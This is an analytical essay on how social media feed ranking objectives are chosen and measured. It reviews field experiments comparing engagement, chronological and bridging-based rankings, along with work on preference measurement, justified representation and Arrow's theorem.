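A user who turns up engagement and turns down constructiveness may get exactly what they want, while some of the harm falls on the people their feed leads them to despise. Kolluri and colleagues worry that people will promote only values that match their politics, and so see a narrower range of views. They add that engagement-based feeds already create such bubbles and give users no explicit way out.

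This objection is a convincing argument against leaving everything to individual choice, but it doesn't show that everyone should have the same objective. A law can limit harm and let users choose within those limits. Australia's does some of both, since it also requires companies to address foreseeable risks of serious harm. The limits may not cover the effects that matter most here. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) calls the bill's protections narrow and contrasts them with the EU's Digital Services Act, in which risks to democracy and elections are central.

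Collective choice can account for effects on other people, but only if those people have a vote. A forum whose members all enjoy mocking outsiders could unanimously approve ranking rules that promote the mockery.

### Who writes the menu

Letting users choose from a menu of values gives power to whoever wrote the menu. Kolluri and colleagues left "Diversity of Content" out of their library of values because no single post can be diverse. Their users also can't ask for proportional representation or a fair division of exposure, because these are properties of a whole list of posts. The library also had no equivalent for some values that participants requested, including "queerness" and "great wealth accumulation".

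The way a menu divides up values also affects the ranking. The library has separate entries for "Helpful" and "Usefulness" but only one for accuracy. If a user sets all three to 0.5, a post that is strongly helpful and useful gets 2 points, while a post that is strongly accurate gets 1. The user may not have meant to give usefulness twice as much weight as accuracy.

The weight people give a value also depends on which other values they are offered. People who saw "Adherence to norms" in a single list gave it an average weight of 0.06, close to indifference, but those with the full library gave it an average of −0.30. The most widely used value in the library, "Knowledge, informativeness", was one of five that the extension showed everyone at the start, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced what people explored.

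Simpler menus have the same problem. In Bonsai, users decide how much popularity matters, but the designers defined popularity as likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies. MySky's users decide how much constructiveness matters, but not how to measure it. Civility classifiers can be biased against African American English. In Australia, the law lets the minister specify which services must offer a choice and how the controls work.

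A menu that anyone can add to reduces this power, which is an advantage of networks like Bluesky. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of values" in which communities propose values and others subscribe to them. They leave open whether a committee should approve each value or communities should be able to add any value that meets basic rules, and who should decide when two values are similar enough to merge. A community could vote on these questions, but someone would first have to decide who may vote and how to count the votes.

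## What field experiments show about the cost of changing the objective

Anyone choosing a ranking objective, whether a company, a user or a community, needs to know what they would give up. The usual worry is that any objective other than engagement will drive people away without making anyone better off. Researchers have begun to test this on real feeds, mostly with browser extensions that record or rearrange what volunteers see.

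The benefit that field experiments measure most often is a fall in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants usually rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users. An extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 moves an average case from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

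| Outcome | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader feels | +0.12 |
| How the reader feels about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

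People slightly preferred the tweets that engagement ranking selected, which gives some support to its defenders. But they liked its political tweets less than the ones in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. For politics at least, how people behave differs from what they prefer on reflection.

Chronological order favours accounts that post often, however, so it is not a neutral standard of comparison. When Milli and colleagues counted which accounts gained and lost most, they found that Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,236 more times in the engagement feeds than in the chronological ones, while Reuters appeared 518 fewer times and the *New York Times* 394 fewer. An account that posts video game deals also lost heavily. Some of the difference between the feeds probably reflects how often news outlets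 post.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's values. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. On average, a person's ranking of the values correlated at 0.30 with how often the values appeared in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with how strongly X's algorithm promoted those values. People had followed accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm picked posts that went slightly against them. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

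Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values, but those that Democrats replied to did not, and X gave replies a heavy weight at the time, though it has since cut it. Replies are deliberate but often express disagreement, which is a problem for the defence of engagement that trusts deliberate actions more than pauses. However, replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, and the researchers could analyse actions from only 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

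### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used their survey to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. Each person had rated about 20 tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers broke them at random.

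This feed was happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than the engagement feed, and it contained less hostility between the parties. That supports the case for reflective utility, because people say they want something calmer than what engagement ranking gives them.

Ranking by stated preference reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side, and reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Compared with the engagement feed, attacks on the other side were about as common, and readers felt no better about that side. Ranking by stated preference can therefore work against bridging. If people still prefer their own side on reflection, improving the survey will not remove this conflict.

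Engagement ranking may also favour a user's own side. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) estimated that, for 51 far-left users, Twitter's algorithm made tweets from far-left accounts they followed 21.8% more visible. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5% to 43%.

When Milli and colleagues broke ties in the stated-preference feed in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other party, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer showed people more of their own side. This did not lower the feed's stated-preference score, because tied tweets have the same score.

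That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to combine two objectives, but the exercise only re-sorted about 20 tweets, roughly half of which engagement ranking had picked. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might find civil ones from the other side that people want to read, but it might also find far more agreeable posts from their own side than it could show. Since nobody used the simulated feed, the exercise gives no estimate of how much engagement a platform would lose by adopting it.

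### Switching the algorithm off, and on

The effects of chronological order are better known. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved random groups of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarization or political attitudes. Parallel studies that removed reshared posts, or demoted sources that shared the user's politics, also found no effect on polarization. These results, published in 2023, seemed to suggest that ranking has little influence on what people think.

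Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) thought this conclusion premature because those experiments had only switched an algorithm off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could also measure the effect of switching the algorithm on.

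| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | no significant change |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | no significant change | no significant change |
| Well-being | no significant change | no significant change |

*Effects in standard deviations.*

Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. Most of the change in attitudes seems to have been among Republicans and independents.

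This is probably because the algorithm changed whom people follow. It showed 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People new to it began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows these accounts, so their feed does not go back to what it was.

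Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge that people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ in some unmeasured way from those who had not. Most participants reported their own compliance with the assigned feed, and 85% said they had stayed on it most or all of the time.

If the explanation is right, an experiment that replaces engagement ranking for a few weeks will underestimate the effects that engagement ranking has already had. It may also underestimate the engagement lost by replacing it. Switching the algorithm off appeared to reduce engagement by less than switching it on had increased it, though the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could be equal. Users who return to chronological order may engage more than they did before using the algorithm because they still follow the accounts it introduced.

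### Moving hostile posts down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) varied only participants' exposure to hostile political posts, whereas switching to chronological order changes everything about a feed at once. A language model checked each political post on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants saw.

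The experiment took place in July and August 2024 and lasted ten days, the first three of which were used only to record people's normal behaviour. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in a test that moved hostile posts down the feed and 529 were in a test that added more of them. Each test had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less sadness and 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but neither difference was detectable in the survey after the experiment. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just telling the researchers what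 they wanted to hear.

One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls and the other saw only 23% more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. A small increase in hostile posts may do as much harm as removing most of them does good. But the 95% interval for the effect of reducing hostile posts ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effects could easily differ in size.

The study's reported effect on engagement changed between versions. In 2024, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in time, likes or reposts, and Milli and colleagues cited that result as a reason for optimism about business metrics. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025. Stanford (2025) presented the tool as a way to reduce partisan rancour without removing political posts or needing X's cooperation. According to ScienceBlog, people whose feeds demoted hostile posts spent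 somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The study therefore no longer supports the claim that demoting hostile posts leaves time on the platform and likes unchanged.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and much longer. Stray and colleagues changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, from September to the following February. They assigned each person at random to a control group or to one of five rankings. Three of the rankings had won a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the two that use Google's Perspective classifiers:

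- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that the classifiers rated as constructive.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected to appeal to both parties.
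- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of what a person saw in a day.

Averaged over all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of polarization to the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from about 40, a change that is not statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of growth.

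They also compare it with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found for warmth towards the other party. But this result is for the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and part of it came from people cooling towards their own side, so the effect on feelings towards opponents was smaller than the comparison suggests.

People's reports of their experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. The questions asked, for example, whether they had learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection or seen something they considered bad for the world. The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than that for the fall in polarization. Well-being did not change, and the narrow margin of error makes more than a very small gain unlikely. News knowledge, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not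 change significantly either, though general trust in other people rose a little.

Time spent per day fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browser with the extension, so these changes amount to roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X.

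X's published ranking formula is a weighted sum of many actions, so it may never have maximised time spent, which would make the increase on X less surprising. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could improve on both business and social measures at once. But people can spend longer on a platform and have a worse experience, and the study gives no separate figure for how people's experience of X changed.

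### Diverse Approval and the other arms

The averages conceal large differences between the rankings:

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
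| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |

*An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.*

Diverse Approval comes closest to the bridging objective, and it did worst on polarization. It was also the only ranking to reduce time spent on X, by about a sixth, but it barely affected time spent on the other two platforms and had the smallest effect on people's reported experience.

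Its implementation may explain some of this. The replacement posts came from a single pool for all users, drawn largely from low-slant news media, civil society groups and politicians, and not matched to anyone's interests. People on X therefore lost political posts that X had chosen for them and got generic ones instead. But Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts, with little personalisation, and time on X rose. Something else must have contributed, but it can't be identified from this experiment.

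More importantly, the ranking used predicted rather than actual approval. A language model predicted how an average Republican and an average Democrat would rate each post from 1 to 5, and a post qualified if both predicted ratings were at least 3. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against real people's ratings. A weak result for this ranking is therefore only weak evidence against ranking by actual approval across groups, as Community Notes does.

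The differences in statistical significance in the table are also weak evidence that some rankings work better than others. If all five reduced polarization by the same 0.027 standard deviations, each would have roughly a one in three chance of producing a significant result with about 1,400 people in each group. We should therefore expect one or two significant results among the five. The estimate for Diverse Approval is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as those of the two most successful rankings.

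Add News shows the clearest trade-off. It had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but also the largest estimated worsening of users' experience, and it did not improve their knowledge of the news. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer". It adds that the organisers had no chance to test the rankings on users and refine them, as a company would. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarization by almost as much with little sign of a worse experience. That makes it the most promising of the five, although the best of five noisy results usually shrinks when the experiment is repeated.

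### The pooled figures for time

The headline figures for time are puzzling because the published averages for all five rankings nearly match the figures for the two Perspective rankings alone. The published averages are −0.368 minutes on Facebook, −0.195 on Reddit and +0.319 on X, and the Perspective figures are −0.369, −0.195 and +0.319. A simple average over the five rankings would be −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13.

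The statistical model may be responsible. It compares people who enrolled on the same date and started treatment on the same date. The control group had no treatment, so the researchers gave its members a hypothetical start date, which in the pooled analysis was mostly that of the Perspective rankings. The other three rankings began about a month later, so they would have had few controls with a matching date and would have contributed very little to the estimate. Stray and colleagues don't discuss the match, so this is only a possible explanation.

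The rise of 0.32 minutes on X is the main evidence that a better feed can hold people's attention for longer. If that figure describes only the two Perspective rankings, the average effect of all five on X is probably less than half as large. The pooled survey results closely match a simple average over the five rankings, so they do not have this problem.

An average over different treatments is also hard to act on, because no platform would use all five rankings in equal parts. Time on X rose on average but fell under one ranking, Diverse Approval, so the average is a poor guide for a company considering that ranking.

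### A custom feed on Bluesky

An extension can only rearrange or supplement what a platform supplies. Custom feeds on Bluesky give researchers more control, and Brady and colleagues used them in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. According to notes about the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website, they assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks in late 2024. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", made extreme users and toxic posts less prominent.

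Compared with chronological order, engagement ranking increased posts about group conflict, morality and emotion by 5% before the election and 23% after it. After the election, people with the engagement feed also rated partisans' dislike of the other side about 4.5 points higher and enjoyed Bluesky less overall. The alternative feed contained 6 to 7% less of this material than the engagement feed and did not reduce people's enjoyment. People with the alternative feed also judged more accurately what other users consider acceptable in political discussion, but the feed had no significant effect on animosity.

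These results match the Twitter audit's findings on what engagement ranking selects. Because they come from a different platform and an algorithm the researchers built themselves, the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Twitter's code. The lower enjoyment also counts against engagement as a measure of value. But Bluesky is a smaller network, and the researchers' imitation of an engagement feed lacked the years of tuning behind a large company's ranking.

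### What a browser extension cannot reach

Most people use social media mainly on their phones, where these browser extensions can't change the feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, about half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. Even if participants overestimated their use, the new rankings reached only a small part of it, and the effects on attitudes might have been larger if the rankings had covered all of it. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser, and recruited only people whose feeds contained some politics. Both choices may help explain why they found a larger effect in a week than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found in months.

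The time measurements have the same gap, since they leave out phone use. If someone bored by the altered feed switched from Facebook on their laptop to Facebook on their phone, the experiment recorded a loss of time even though the company had lost nothing. If the altered feed put them off Facebook altogether, the experiment missed most of the loss.

An experiment on a few thousand people scattered across a platform also can't show what would happen if everyone had the new ranking. Participants' friends still see the old feed and share what they find there, and people who post for a living have no reason to write differently for such a small audience. For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect, perhaps rightly, that a full rollout would reduce polarization more, but their experiment doesn't test this.

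The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also had an unusual sample. It contacted over 250,000 people, of whom about 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparisons between groups are probably fair. But people who keep a research extension for months may be more patient than most, so a ranking that mildly annoys them might drive others away.

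Auditors can avoid recruiting participants by using artificial accounts. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with such accounts and collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. TikTok treated accounts trained on Republican content differently from those trained on Democratic content. Such audits can show what a platform recommends, but they can't measure whether the feed satisfies users' preferences or changes their attitudes, because artificial accounts have neither.

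### Which trade-offs are established

The evidence of lost engagement is strongest for abandoning personalised ranking. The Meta studies, the experiment on X and companies' internal tests all suggest that people engage less with a chronological feed. Neither of the two large experiments found that a chronological feed reduced affective polarization. Someone might still want chronological order because it is simple and predictable, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to reduce partisan hostility over weeks or months.

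Rankings that stay close to the existing feed and adjust it for hostile or constructive content seem to lose much less engagement. Time spent fell slightly in the final version of Piccardi and colleagues' study, and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge it rose or fell depending on the platform and the ranking. These experiments show that changing to a better objective can reduce engagement but does not always do so. None of them measured advertising revenue or retention over several years, which matter more to a company than a few minutes of use a day.

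The benefits are small and narrow. Two experiments found warmer feelings towards the other party or a smaller gap between the parties, and both relied on classifiers designed to detect hostile or constructive posts. Neither the longest experiment nor the one on X improved well-being. The evidence here is weakest for reflective utility, because the only feed ranked by stated preference was a simulation with 20 tweets per person.

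None of these studies tested justified representation or a Lorenz criterion on a live feed. One obstacle is access to data. An extension can read a post and its like count but usually not who liked it, and justified representation depends on that information. A Lorenz criterion for creators requires everyone's rankings at once. Outside researchers have therefore tested objectives that a classifier can apply to the text of a single post. Other tests could be possible on Bluesky, where likes are public and researchers can build complete feeds. Some of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are already developing open-source ranking software for it. A comment section would suit justified representation even better because all its readers share one list, but researchers would have to randomise whole discussions instead of individual users.

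## Whether preferences can be measured and combined well enough

Even a company that can see every like and every feed has to turn those records into an objective. Baum (2020), writing about AI systems designed to follow society's views, divides such a task into three decisions: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that designers can't avoid any of the three because society has no single aggregate view for a system to discover. Measurement errors also carry over into every aggregation method.

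### Two users with the same clicks

Suppose an app offers a gossip video and a documentary, and the user can also close it. In Anwar and colleagues' model, people choose by a mixture of enrichment, which is what they value on reflection, and temptation. Here are two invented users who give each of these half the weight:

| Option | Choice score (both users) | User 1: enrichment | User 1: temptation | User 2: enrichment | User 2: temptation |
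|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip video | 6 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Documentary | 5 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Closing the app | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Both users watch the gossip if it is available, and otherwise the documentary. But user 1 would be better off closing the app than watching the gossip, while user 2 gets more from the gossip than from anything else. We can't tell them apart by collecting more clicks, because every choice depends only on the score. For an item with score s, any enrichment u predicts the same behaviour if we set temptation to 2s − u.

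The platform therefore needs evidence that depends on enrichment in some other way. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. If enrichment gets 75% of the weight in ratings, user 1 rates the gossip 4 and user 2 rates it 7, so the platform can tell them apart. But the platform has to know the weights. A rating of 5 would imply an enrichment of 4 if the weight is 75%, but only 1 if it is 60%.

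Platforms can survey users directly about value, but they have to predict most of the answers. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers, which means the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in those answers. Such predictions may be good enough to compare two versions of a feed across millions of users, where unsystematic errors cancel out, but they are poor at distinguishing between individual users.

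### A button as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, took their extra evidence from the "See less often" button that Twitter users could press on a notification about a tweet. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value, and they call such a signal an anchor.

The method treats value as a yes-or-no fact that the platform can't observe. Suppose that, among people who open a notification, 10% of those who don't value it press the button, and nobody who values it does. If 1,000 opened notifications lead to 30 presses, about 300 had no value, so the probability that an opened notification has value is 70%. If 1,000 retweeted notifications lead to 2 presses, about 20 had no value, so the probability for a retweeted notification is 98%. The platform can estimate this probability for any combination of actions and rank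 by it, instead of choosing weights by hand.

Milli and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions. The button must carry some information about value whatever else the user did, pressing it must not affect the user's other actions, and a press must mean the same thing whether or not the user opened the notification first.

The calculation depends on the 10%, which Twitter couldn't observe either. The researchers estimated the equivalent figures by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, so the results depend on a guess about value as well as on the button.

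They fitted the model to three days of notifications. The estimated probability of value was 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video, 0.84 after following a link, 0.93 after a reply, and about 0.95 or higher after a favourite or retweet. But in a version that left out any connection between opening a notification and pressing the button, a click lowered the probability from its starting point of 0.5 to 0.32. The researchers realised that people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and press the button afterwards. Adding that connection reversed the conclusion. The correction is sensible, but they made it because the first results looked wrong to them, so their expectations influenced the final estimates.

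The figure for replies calls for caution because someone who replies in anger and never presses the button looks like someone who valued the tweet. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts Democrats replied to on X did not fit their values. Milli and colleagues similarly reject favourites as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They suggest checking the model against surveys.

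Temptation is a problem for the anchor too. User 1 may never press "See less often" on gossip, because in the moment they want to see more of it.

### Return visits as evidence

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back. They suppose that a tempting visit draws the user back soon but has no lasting effect, while the effect of a valuable one fades slowly. The rate at which a user returns is

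rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum covers all past visits, and s is the time since each one. μ is the base rate, α₁ is how tempting the visit was, and α₂ is how valuable it was. These two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂ respectively, where β₁ is larger.

If β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as in their simulations, and time is measured in days, a mostly tempting visit (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) adds 1.7 to the rate immediately afterwards. A mostly valuable visit (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) adds 0.8. A day later, the tempting visit adds only 0.07 and the valuable one 0.15. The timing of returns therefore contains information that the number of clicks does not.

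Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would determine both effects if the effects fade at different speeds, the user sees sufficiently varied content, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. The last condition rules out a feed that adapts after each visit.

The proof separates a fast effect from a slow one, but Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow one reflects utility. They say they don't model long-term addiction, so a habit that brings someone back every evening for years would count as value, as it does when a company maximises retention.

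The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. It recovered the users' preferences well, except when both effects faded at the same speed. It also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 visits for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. A company could pool the records of similar people, as the researchers suggest, but it would then be estimating the tastes of a group.

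A platform may be able to serve people better without measuring what they value. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform that shows several items at once, so it can place a few risky items, which some users may value highly, next to popular ones. In the model, a sufficiently patient platform comes close to both the best possible utility and the best possible engagement.

### Votes that nobody cast

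Proportional representation and bridging need less information than this, often only whether a user approves of a post. But most users never see most posts. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, the average participant voted on about 5% of the 197 comments.

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, work out how many votes a platform needs to guarantee justified representation (JR), which protects large enough groups that agree on something. Suppose a platform has two slots for comments, half the users approve only of comment 1, and the other half approve only of comments 2 and 3. JR requires showing comment 1. But all three comments have 50% approval, and if each user has voted on at most one of them, the platform can't tell them apart. Picking two at random leaves out comment 1 a third of the time.

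The platform needs people to vote on the right combinations of comments, and 197 comments make 19,306 pairs. If it decides in advance which comments each person will see, the number of queries it needs grows at least with the square of the number of comments. For some longer lists, it grows at least with the eleventh power, so doubling the number of comments multiplies the number of queries needed by about 2,000.

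Letting earlier votes determine what later participants see requires far fewer voters. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm keeps a provisional list and shows it to newcomers along with some other comments. If one of the other comments would add enough to the list's score under proportional approval voting, it replaces the listed comment whose removal lowers the score least. When no such comment remains, the list satisfies extended justified representation (EJR), the stronger version that also protects larger groups' claims to several comments. The number of voters the algorithm needs grows only slightly faster than the number of comments.

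In the worst case, the formula in their theorem still gives an upper limit of about 4.3 billion voters for a list of 5 out of 197 comments, with 20 votes per person and 95% confidence. The limit falls to about 13 million if the guarantee covers only groups twice the usual size.

Real discussions seem to be far easier. Halpern and colleagues used data from 13 Polis discussions with between 87 and 1,000 voters, each of whom voted on 20 comments. An improved version of the algorithm, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often, met a sufficient condition for EJR in 83% of cases. Counting approvals failed the same condition in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. However, most of the votes in the original data were missing, so the researchers had to fill them in with predictions before running the test.

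A platform can also check what its existing votes establish. Suppose the stock contains no post e, so d is the only post that all five members of group R like, and the list is a, b, c. Three of R's members have voted for d and the other two haven't seen it. JR protects groups of four or more, so a vote for d from either of the two would show that the list violates JR. If neither likes d, the list satisfies it. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) proves that, in one model of partial votes, a computer can efficiently check whether a list might satisfy JR and whether it is certain to. This list might satisfy JR but isn't certain to.

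Adaptive voting requires control over which comments people see. Early voters influence what later ones vote on, and comments that arrive late may get too few votes for the guarantee to cover them. An ordinary feed instead shows people what they already seem to like, so it collects little information about what each group thinks of the other's posts.

### When a language model fills in the votes

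Platforms could instead predict the missing approvals, as researchers did when they tested JR on comments about campus protests. Halpern and colleagues think that inferring missing votes from those of similar users is unlikely to preserve worst-case guarantees like theirs. Language models can also predict approvals from the text of a post and what a person has said before.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes first proving what a rule would guarantee if the language model answered every question perfectly, then testing how close real models come to that. The proofs remain valid as models improve.

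A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), shows how errors weaken such a guarantee. Its system selects statements to represent a population and can have a model write new ones. If predicted utilities can be wrong by up to β, and a newly written statement can fall short of the best one by up to δ, a group may miss out on a statement worth up to 2β + δ more to its members than the one they got. One algorithm achieves this bound, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller one. The prediction error counts twice because the predicted utility can be too high for the statement the group got and too low for the alternative. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, with β at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the possible loss is 0.25.

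With yes-or-no approvals, a small error can remove a group's claim. If the twelve-user example had twelve million people in the same proportions, again without post e, R would be 41.7% of the audience and would need 33.3% to claim one of three slots. If the model missed 10% of R's approvals of d, it would detect approvals from 37.5% of the audience, and R would keep its claim. If it missed 30%, it would detect only 29.2%, and the platform would conclude that a, b, c satisfies JR, although five million people approve of nothing on the list.

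Errors in the other direction can do the same damage. If the model wrongly predicts that many members of R like post a, the algorithm treats those members as already represented. A larger audience averages out chance errors but not systematic ones, and a model may well be worse at predicting the views of people who have written little or whose opinions are unusual. Better models will reduce these errors, but a platform can measure them only by asking real people. It must ask enough people in each small group, and those groups may be hard to identify in advance.

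### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose that a platform knew everyone's preferences exactly. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each person and return one collective ranking. With at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all of these conditions:

1. Universal domain: it returns a complete and consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
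2. Unanimity: if everyone ranks P above Q, so does the collective ranking.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of P and Q depends only on how each person orders P and Q.
4. No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

The Borda rule violates the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three posts, it gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. If three users rank the posts P, Q, R and two rank them Q, R, P, then Q wins with 7 points to P's 6. If the author of R deletes it, P beats Q by 3 points to 2, although no user has changed how they rank P against Q.

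Adding up comparable numerical utilities meets all four conditions. The sum always produces a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the scores of P and Q don't depend on R. A recommender that uses such a sum drops the restriction that the rule can use only the order in which each person ranks the options.

Measuring preferences with numbers is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Suppose Ana values P at 3 and Q at 1, while Ben values P at 0 and Q at 1. P has the higher total, 3 to 2. If we multiply Ben's numbers by 4, they still describe the same choices, but Q now has the higher total, 5 to 3. Economists therefore generally hold that people's utilities can't be compared on the basis of their choices, and Arrow's result extends to utilities that can't be compared between people.

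Different objectives require different comparisons between users. To maximise a sum, the platform must know whether Ben's loss is larger than Ana's gain. It doesn't need to know who is happier overall, since adding 10 to both of Ben's numbers doesn't change which option has the higher total. It does need to know this if its objective favours the worst off.

Counting approvals compares people's preferences by a convention that each approval is worth one point. Another convention rescales each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, but then their favourite and least favourite items affect the gap between every other pair, so the third condition fails again. Economists often use money as the common unit in auctions, but Boutilier and colleagues point out that recommenders usually have no payments to use. They think it remains to be seen how much generality is lost by assuming that utilities are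 comparable.

### The same conditions in collaborative filtering

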